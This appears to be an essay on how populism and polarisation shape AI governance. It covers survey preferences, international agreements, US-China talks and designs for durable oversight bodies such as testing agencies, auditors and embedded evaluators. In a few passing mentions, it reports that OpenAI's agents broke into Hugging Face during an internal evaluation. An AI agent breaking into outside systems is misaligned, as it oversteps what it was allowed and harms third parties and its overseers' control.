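Populists claim to speak for the people, so it helps to know what people in different countries want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment they repeated in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country.

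Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose the proposal they preferred in each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether their goal was people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same goal in about 43 percent of pairs. When the goals differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about 3 points in each case.

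| | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| China | Safety, but the difference could be chance | Governments | National |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
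| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |

Left-wing and right-wing respondents gave similar answers. The researchers had expected the left to prefer government authority more strongly, but found only a modest difference. This fits the small party gaps on safety rules in American polls. But the researchers measured ideology with three economic questions, about income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, so they could have missed divisions over national identity or elites.

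Lundgren and Tallberg defined an elite of 1,632 people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, and compared them with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, so a populist could say with some justification that elites care less about AI safety than ordinary people do. But the elite's preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger, so ordinary people were less eager to put the state in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison, and it needs repeating.

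The preference for safety may also be weaker in practice than in the experiment because, as in some of the American polls, respondents gave up nothing by choosing the safer option. None of the proposals concerned the training or release of frontier models. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, though excluding them hardly changed the results.

### Which elite the populists attack

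Populist parties differ on whether AI rules should be stricter or looser, and a party's position may depend on whom it counts as the elite. Sanders means billionaires, and he wants to restrict what they build. Milei means politicians, so he can treat the heads of technology companies as allies against them. Much of Europe's radical right means officials in Brussels, which makes an EU regulation an easy target. This explanation fits the cases well, but only in hindsight, and it doesn't explain why so many of the European parties voted for the AI Act in 2024.

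The comparison suggests that populists are not the only reason AI rules weaken. Mainstream parties delayed the EU's AI Act without needing the radical right's support, and the UK's Labour government failed to introduce the frontier AI law it had promised. Concern for investment and competitiveness was enough to cause both outcomes.

We can't learn much from Italy and Argentina about what happened at CAISI or between Trump and the AI companies. Meloni and Milei have no frontier developers to reward or punish, and neither inherited a testing body like CAISI. Few governments outside the United States and China have either. The United Kingdom has a testing body and a frontier developer, Google DeepMind, so a Reform government would be a much better test of how populists treat them. France may provide an earlier test, because it is home to Mistral, the EU's best-known AI developer, and National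 Rally will compete for the presidency in April 2027.

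## Agreements between governments

If one government restrains its AI developers, developers in another country may simply take the lead, so governments have a reason to agree on limits together. Populism and polarisation can each prevent such an agreement. A populist government may refuse to join because the agreement would give outsiders a say in national policy. The government of a polarised country may want to join but be unable to convince others that the country will keep to the agreement, because the opposition could withdraw from it after winning the next election.

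### Objections to outside constraint

Populists can easily attack international organisations for employing unelected experts, while nationalists object to them because they are foreign. *International Organizations in a New Era of Populist Nationalism* (Copelovitch and Pevehouse, 2019) treats populism and nationalism as separate forces and notes that both kinds of objection vary a lot between countries. A nationalist might therefore accept an AI treaty that favours his country's companies, and a left-wing populist might accept one that restrains billionaires.

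In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. They found that geopolitical factors, such as how far a state's preferences had moved away from those of other members, mattered more than nationalism. But most of these withdrawals happened before the recent wave of populist leaders, so populism may matter more now.

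Populists can also weaken an organisation without leaving it. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) argue that they do so by withholding or distorting information. An international system for overseeing AI would be especially vulnerable to this, because it would depend on governments to share test results and report incidents.

International organisations can sometimes improve their image among populists by presenting themselves as working for the people. Clark and Fan found this in *Populist Perceptions of Global Governance*, using Twitter data and survey experiments that varied how an organisation was described. *Politicizing International Cooperation* (De Vries, Hobolt and Walter, 2021) notes that popular opposition has blocked some international institutions and led countries to leave others, but that movements such as the youth climate protests have demanded more cooperation.

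### Promises that outlast a president

Democracies have traditionally been good at keeping promises to other countries. Myrick (2025) argues in *Polarization and International Politics* that polarisation is eroding this advantage. Voters and legislatures normally restrain a leader who wants to abandon a sensible policy. In a polarised country, voters may forgive almost anything their own side's leader does, and legislators from the leader's party may stop objecting. Myrick supports the argument with comparisons between countries, opinion surveys, experiments, data on politicians' behaviour and interviews with policymakers.

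The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how a change of president can undo an international commitment. Barack Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. While he was negotiating it, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump withdrew in 2018, after Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad.

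In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, published in 2022, Myrick found that people prompted to think about American polarisation rated the relationship between the two countries lower. The prompt affected their long-term view of the United States more than their immediate concerns about its foreign policy. However, the participants were members of the public, and diplomats may already have taken American polarisation into account.

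*Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) found that external threats did little to reduce polarisation between the US parties. The evidence came from congressional speeches, opinion polls and an experiment that emphasised a threat from China. But the survival of an AI agreement depends on whether the parties disagree about that agreement. If both want it, a change of president need not end it, however much their supporters dislike each other.

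### When restraint pays

Suppose two states agree to hold back from a dangerous kind of AI training. Compared with having no agreement, each state gains 2 if both hold back, but loses 3 if it holds back while the other abandons the deal. If the chance of abandonment is r, a state that holds back gains 2(1 − r) − 3r, or 2 − 5r, on average, which is positive only if r is below 0.4.

Suppose the other state is a polarised democracy whose opposition has an even chance of winning the next election. If the opposition would certainly cancel the deal after winning, r is 0.5 and restraint isn't worthwhile, even though both current governments want the deal. If there is only a 50% chance that it would cancel after winning, r falls to 0.25 and restraint becomes worthwhile.

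Verification can make the first of these deals worthwhile. If inspectors or monitoring equipment would reveal a violation early enough for the restrained state to catch up, that state's loss falls from 3 to 1. Restraint is then worthwhile if 2(1 − r) is greater than r, which is true when r is below two thirds. The risk of detection may also discourage cheating, which lowers r.

Verification is most useful against secret cheating. A new American president who wanted to leave an AI agreement would probably announce it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal, and a long notice period would then help the other side more than inspectors would. Trump withdrew from that deal even though international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept its commitments.

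The two obstacles also make each other harder to overcome. Inspections would let a state risk an agreement with a polarised country, but foreign inspectors in American data centres are the kind of outside constraint a populist government is most likely to reject.

Governments can avoid much of this difficulty by making smaller agreements. For example, a government might gain 0.5 from an exchange of testing methods if the other side keeps cooperating, and lose 0.1 if the other side stops. The exchange is then worthwhile on average as long as r, the probability that the other side stops, is below about 0.83.

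### The Paris refusal and the institutes

The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, produced a declaration on AI risks that both the United States and China signed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

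The Trump administration's refusal to sign looks like an objection to outside constraint as such, since the declaration wasn't binding and signing it would have had few consequences. But the British Labour government didn't sign either, complaining that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't address national security enough. A conventional deregulating government might have refused too. The administration may also have objected to the word "inclusive", since it was already fighting diversity programmes at home.

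A year later the United States joined more than 80 countries and organisations in endorsing the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was also voluntary. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The administration was evidently willing to sign a general statement as long as nobody could enforce it.

Technical cooperation survived the change of president better than the summits' safety agenda did. Ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link their national AI institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November with the United States as chair. In December 2025 its members removed "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, and CAISI was still testing models with its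 British counterpart in July 2026. Members that exchange test methods lose little if one of them leaves. But China isn't a member, so the two countries with the most advanced developers can't use the network to reach agreements with each other.

### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under Biden. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks stalled because the two delegations' political and technical members didn't match up. They advised the Trump administration to limit any new talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and to leave out export controls.

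| Meeting | What the leaders agreed on AI | How the agreement became public |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statements from both governments |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | Their governments would hold talks on AI | A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, and a dialogue with its next exchange in November | Written statements from both governments |
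| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions, with "joint guardrails" to follow | Remarks by Bessent and Trump |

China and the United States agreed in May to hold intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held a first exchange on AI during trade talks in September, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Trump gave a different impression in public, writing on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later the governments announced the incident channel, but Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according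 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The incident channel could be useful even without any restraint on AI development. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether it was a deliberate attack. But an investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who will answer the call.

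Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Accounts of the meeting describe no such exchange. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on launching any "major military operation" without a human. Under either version, it is unclear whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

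The US-China agreement on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

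On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or give a date for them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). So far, the November talks have produced a spoken promise about military AI and this plan for guardrails. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

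### Could a populist concede more?

People often say that only Richard Nixon could go to China, because nobody suspected such a firm anti-communist of being soft. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), using survey experiments in which fictional leaders made peace offers to a rival. Hawks had more room to make such offers than doves, partly because voters had more confidence in offers from hawks. A populist whose supporters trust him not to give in to foreigners might have the same advantage.

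Trump's record with Xi gives this argument some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that Biden could not "afford to appear conciliatory" when he met Xi in 2023, because both US parties were hostile to China. Trump has called Xi his friend and promised joint guardrails, even though most Republican voters in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to regulate AI alone.

But Biden obtained the promise on nuclear weapons a year later without a populist's following. Trump's agreement covers more kinds of military decision, but Biden's at least appeared in writing. A conventional politician with a long record of toughness could also have the advantage of being a hawk.

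Trump has not yet made a concession that would test his supporters' trust, such as offering to slow American development or admit inspectors. His Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and during that trip he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, thought Trump had more freedom to hold talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. Safety incidents may also have changed Trump's mind. By November he had replaced the national cyber director after a series of technology outages.

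A personal agreement between leaders may also end when one of them leaves office. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump leaves office in January 2029. If Chinese officials take him at his word, they may see a low r until then and a much higher one afterwards, so they would have little reason to make sacrifices that would benefit them only in the 2030s.

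They could be too pessimistic. In September the Democrat Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators wrote to Trump to support the talks and ask for a formal agreement with technological verification (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). A Democratic president would therefore probably continue the talks. The greater risk may be a Republican successor who is more hostile to China, or Trump changing his mind again.

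### What a Democratic Congress can do

Congress can't negotiate with China, make Trump ask for inspections, or make him keep a spoken promise to Xi. The Cantwell letter had no legal force, and the terms announced three days later did not mention verification.

If Trump did negotiate a treaty, he would need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the Democrats, as they would to override a veto. A treaty is harder to obtain than an executive agreement and usually more durable, but it isn't permanent. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, after giving the required six months' notice.

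Congress could make the American side of a deal last longer by writing it into law. For example, a statute could forbid the US military to launch a major operation without a human decision. That would lower China's estimate of r, because a later president couldn't revoke the statute alone. But the statute wouldn't bind China, and Trump could veto it. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some sceptical Republicans might support Democratic AI legislation, but that Trump has objected to anything that could hold back the industry.

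Congress has more influence through its control of funding. It could fund research on verification and pay for more CAISI experts to join the talks, or refuse to fund any part of a deal it disliked. It could also limit what Trump can offer Xi, as the proposed chip restrictions in the defence bill would. Such limits would stop him from trading away security for a friendly summit, but might also remove something he could offer in return for inspections.

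Finally, the new majorities can demand information. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the executive branch to send Congress the text of international agreements, and to write down those made orally. If the administration argues that the Shenzhen understanding was too informal to qualify under the Act, committees could call Bessent to testify about which military decisions it covers and whether Xi accepted the same terms.

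## Institutions that can outlast a change of power

Most federal oversight of AI depends on who is president. To last, it needs arrangements that would keep working under a president who dislikes them.

### Why new agencies start out weak

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that politicians rarely design agencies to work well. A party that creates an agency knows its opponents may one day run it, so it constrains the agency with detailed rules, which also make it slow. The party usually needs votes from some of those opponents, who ask for features that weaken the agency. When Congress created the federal workplace safety agency in 1970, unions wanted the Labor Department to control everything, while business groups wanted the power divided. Congress gave employers' appeals to a separate commission.

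AI laws are open to the same bargaining. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on orders to stop a dangerous model may be a reasonable protection for companies, but someone who wanted a weak regulator would also ask for it.

In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), Rui de Figueiredo argued that parties insulate their policies, making them hard for later governments to control or reverse, mainly when they expect to be out of power most of the time. Suppose an agency is worth 10 to a party while that party governs and 0 while its opponents do. Insulation makes the agency worth 4 all the time, because rules that bind the opponents also bind the party. A party that expects to govern 30 percent of the time would average only 3 without insulation, so it insulates the agency. A party that expects to govern half the time would average 5, so it doesn't.

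Polarisation can change the second party's choice. If its opponents would use the agency against the party's allies, the agency might be worth −5 to the party when they hold power. The average without insulation is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so an evenly matched party now prefers the 4 it would get with insulation. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wants the parties to agree on limits for federal regulators before it becomes clear who will probably win the White House in 2029, while each still has reason to fear the other.

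David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 percent of the US agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997, and that political turnover made termination more likely. Lewis later found that agencies lasted longer if their design limited the president's control, for example by placing them outside the cabinet departments or under a board. But strong support may both help an agency get these protections and help it last, so the design may explain only part of its longer life. An agency can also survive but lose much of what made it useful.

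The main designs for AI oversight protect against different threats:

| Design | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body with its own statute and funding | Abolition by executive order, yearly budget cuts | The president appoints a head who does little or withholds results |
| Commission with fixed terms | One official deciding alone, abrupt changes of policy | The president fires members who disagree |
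| Licensed private auditors | Loss of expertise after an election | Auditors please the companies that pay them |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Companies hiding problems with unreleased models | The company withdraws access |
| Parallel rules in several jurisdictions | Repeal by one government | Preemption, or the same pressure everywhere |

### A testing body with its own money

CAISI receives money from Congress each year but has no founding statute, so a commerce secretary can rename it or change its mission. A statute would prevent a president from closing it by order. Funding it through a levy on developers could also protect it if Congress tried to cut its budget.

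The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows the limits of this protection. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 Russell Vought, then the bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment and ordered staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half.

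CAISI's troubles of 2026 came from the White House, so separate funding would not have prevented them. A legal duty to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days and to explain any omissions might have helped more. Someone could then ask a court to enforce the deadline. The law would need an exception for details that help attackers, and an administration that wanted to hide a result would probably try to stretch that exception.

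### Commissioners after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A commission spreads power among several members, usually from both parties, whose terms end in different years, so a new president has to wait to get a majority. This works only if the president cannot fire members just for disagreeing with him.

The FTC had this protection from 1914. Its members served seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump fired the Democratic commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

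On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which are executive powers. Because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, he concluded, the president must be able to fire the people who use it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause.

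Congress can still give commissioners fixed terms, but those terms now only limit how long they can serve. A president who wants a different majority can create one on the first day in office by removing commissioners.

The Court made an exception for Federal Reserve governors, upholding their protection by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. This is the only exception so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court left other questions open, including whether removal protections still apply to judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court and to "inferior officers", who work under an agency head. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority also made no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents support them.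 If those protections fell too, a president could more easily fire CAISI's technical staff.

An AI commission that licensed models or fined companies would almost certainly fall under the ruling. One that only tested models and published the results might not, because Roberts distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But that is far from certain. The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents and can't fine anyone, yet National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists it among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt.

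Congress has other ways to limit one-party control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or more than a bare majority to approve it. For example, a five-member AI commission might need four votes to act. If the president fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three couldn't use the commission against the president's critics, but they couldn't enforce anything either, which would suit a president who wanted no oversight. The National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired a member.

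The ruling can be explained without populism. Conservative lawyers had wanted this result for decades. The Court had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* since 2010, and Trump's firings gave it the opportunity to finish doing so.

### What happened to central banks

Central banks are the best-known example of institutions that politicians have deliberately made independent. A government that sets interest rates is tempted to cut them before an election and deal with inflation afterwards, so many countries leave the decision to a bank whose governor is hard to dismiss. AI creates a similar temptation, since a government can benefit from investment now and leave its successor to deal with any accident.

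Populists have often bypassed this protection without abolishing it. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Michael Gavin and Mark Manger, 2023) found that populist politicians were more likely than others to put public pressure on their central banks. Populists were also more likely to get the interest rates they wanted, unless financial markets constrained them.

Turkey is an extreme case of political control over a central bank. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after the bank raised interest rates. The bank later cut rates while prices were rising quickly, and official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. After his re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let a new team raise the main rate from 8.5 to 50 percent. In Hungary, the central bank governor's fixed term delayed Viktor Orbán's control of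 the bank only until 2013, when the term ended and Orbán gave the job to his economy minister, György Matolcsy.

In the United States, the legal protection of Federal Reserve governors against removal has held so far. In August 2025 Trump tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, citing allegations of mortgage fraud. The Supreme Court let her stay while she challenged the removal, because Trump had not given her the notice and hearing that the law required. The Court did not decide whether the allegations justified removing her.

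An AI regulator couldn't easily claim the same exception. The Court based it on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the country's early leaders had kept free of presidential control. The early United States had no comparable body for testing dangerous technology.

A central bank's job is also easier to define. Many central banks aim for a published inflation rate, often 2 percent, and anyone can check the monthly figures. There is no agreed figure for how much risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable, and several years without a disaster could be due to good oversight or to luck. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should give power to insulated officials only if the goal can be stated clearly and the public's preferences are fairly settled. By that standard, insulated experts could measure whether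 a model can carry out a cyberattack, but elected politicians should decide how much risk to accept.

The technical facts also change faster in AI. A Federal Reserve governor can serve for fourteen years. An AI commissioner whose term of the same length ended in 2026 would have started a decade before ChatGPT came out, and much of what they learned in office might have been out of date by the end.

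Investors can punish a government for attacking its central bank by selling the country's currency or bonds within hours. But they might reward a government for weakening AI oversight if they expected companies to grow faster as a result.

### Private auditors and who pays them

If a president can fire any regulator, legislators can give part of the work to people the president doesn't employ. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) accepts that the government would still license auditors and could influence them. But officials would review a licence only occasionally, whereas they can direct an agency every day, and a president couldn't dismiss an auditor's director. Private organisations can also pay scarce experts more than the civil service does.

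California set up such a system on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending organizations that lose their independence, misrepresent their work or fail to protect their computer systems.

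AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not check their own earlier work. They also may not use anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit.

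Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a company's AI can consider an audit done to the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. That gives companies some incentive to get one. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers.

California's system also depends partly on who is governor. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a state AI commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints. Nine days after signing it, Governor Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline. He leaves office in January 2027, and his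 successor could revoke the order but not the law's deadline.

The most serious objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. SB 813 lets them accept market-rate payment from a company as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. There are also only a few frontier developers, so losing one client could ruin a specialised firm.

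Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

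California could try something similar by charging every large developer a fee and assigning each one an auditor at random. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would be enough without the repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement is also harder for an AI model than for a chimney, because testing a frontier model requires access to it and a lot of computing power.

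METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to rely on OpenAI for this when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The credits paid for access to a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. There is no public evidence that this softened METR's findings, but another investigator might hesitate to criticise a company whose help it would need again.

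Andrew Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that auditors and CAISI should measure what models can do, and elected officials should decide how to respond. If several organisations publish measurements, no administration can hide an inconvenient result by ignoring it. Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, so he has an interest in this argument.

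Nothing in the proposal would force an administration to respect a measurement it disliked, a problem raised in a reader's reply to the article. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 even though the company disputed that the reported weakness was serious. Independent results would at least have helped the public judge whether it was. Auditors are therefore more useful for exposing hidden facts than for preventing bad decisions.

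### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026).

These evaluators could see problems that tests before a release would miss. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began during an internal evaluation. A new president also couldn't remove them, since their presence would depend on a company's promise.

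But the company could remove the evaluators, just as Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development. Their access would be more secure if a law required it. Newsom's order asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether verification organisations could work on site at frontier developers, which could be a step towards such a law.

Nuclear power offers a more secure model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. They are federal employees with a legal right of access, so a plant's owner can't send them away.

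Legal access doesn't guarantee independence, though. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review how it supervised banks. Beim reported in 2009 that its staff had become too deferential to the bankers. AI evaluators could face more pressure to defer, because many may hope for a well-paid job at the company they evaluate.

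### Rules in several jurisdictions

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier developers, so a company could still owe duties to three of them if the fourth repealed its law. If each had a 30 percent chance of dropping its rules within five years, and the four decisions were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent.

But they aren't independent, since Congress could displace all three state laws at once. If the chance of that is also 30 percent, the chance of losing every law is at least 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. It would be higher if American pressure or fear of falling behind led Europe to follow.

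Separate rules also cost more to follow. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept similar audits done for other purposes.

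States also can't duplicate everything the federal government does. They can require reports and audits, but they can't easily replace its access to classified intelligence or negotiate with China. If CAISI stopped working, other laws would still make some information public, but they wouldn't replace all of its work.

### The democratic objection

The better these institutions resist politicians, the less voters can change by electing different politicians. Roberts made this point in *Slaughter*, writing that the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly.

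Some scholars of populism share the worry. Cas Mudde has described populism as an illiberal democratic response to undemocratic liberalism, meaning that voters turn to populists after elites have taken important questions out of politics. In Jan-Werner Müller's view, neither technocrats nor populists see much need for debate, because technocrats believe there is only one correct policy and populists believe there is only one true will of the people.

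It is harder to show that insulation causes populism. In Italy, the populist Five Star Movement won about a quarter of the vote in 2013, after Mario Monti, an unelected economist, had led a government of experts from November 2011. That is suggestive, but Italy was also in a deep recession. Government by experts also has support in many countries. In a 2017 Pew survey of 38 countries, a median of 49 percent said that letting experts, rather than elected officials, decide what is best for the country was a good way to govern.

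The objection may be stronger for AI than for interest rates, because voters who distrust AI companies could easily see a commission of those companies' former employees as part of the same elite.

One reply is to let ordinary people help make the value judgments through a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. A citizens' assembly on AI could discuss how much risk is acceptable, leaving experts to measure whether a model exceeds that level.

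There is some evidence that such discussion reduces polarisation. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a weekend to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and felt more warmly towards each other. But most voters will never attend an assembly, and they may distrust one whose members they didn't choose.

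Politicians can also ignore the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but weakened or rejected many of them. In early 2024, Belgium convened about 60 randomly chosen people to discuss Europe's AI policy. They had little chance to influence the AI Act, because negotiators had already agreed on its text.

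An AI regulator might make its decisions easier to accept by publishing its reasons, which it could do without revealing dangerous details. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues tested different kinds of openness using invented accounts of decisions in Swedish schools. People accepted a decision more readily if officials explained it carefully afterwards, even when the officials had made it behind closed doors. School decisions are less divisive than AI, though, and a good explanation may not persuade someone who distrusts the person giving it.

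Elected legislators can also review the experts' work. Congress could require a regulator to testify twice a year, as the chair of the Federal Reserve does, and change its powers by passing a law. But it can't overturn a decision without sending the measure to the president, because the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in 1983. Congress could make an agency's powers expire unless it renewed them every five years. This would force a public debate, but in a deadlocked Congress, opponents could abolish the agency by doing nothing. Congress could instead require a vote every five years but let the agency continue unless it voted to repeal the agency's powers. That would force the debate without giving opponents the advantage.
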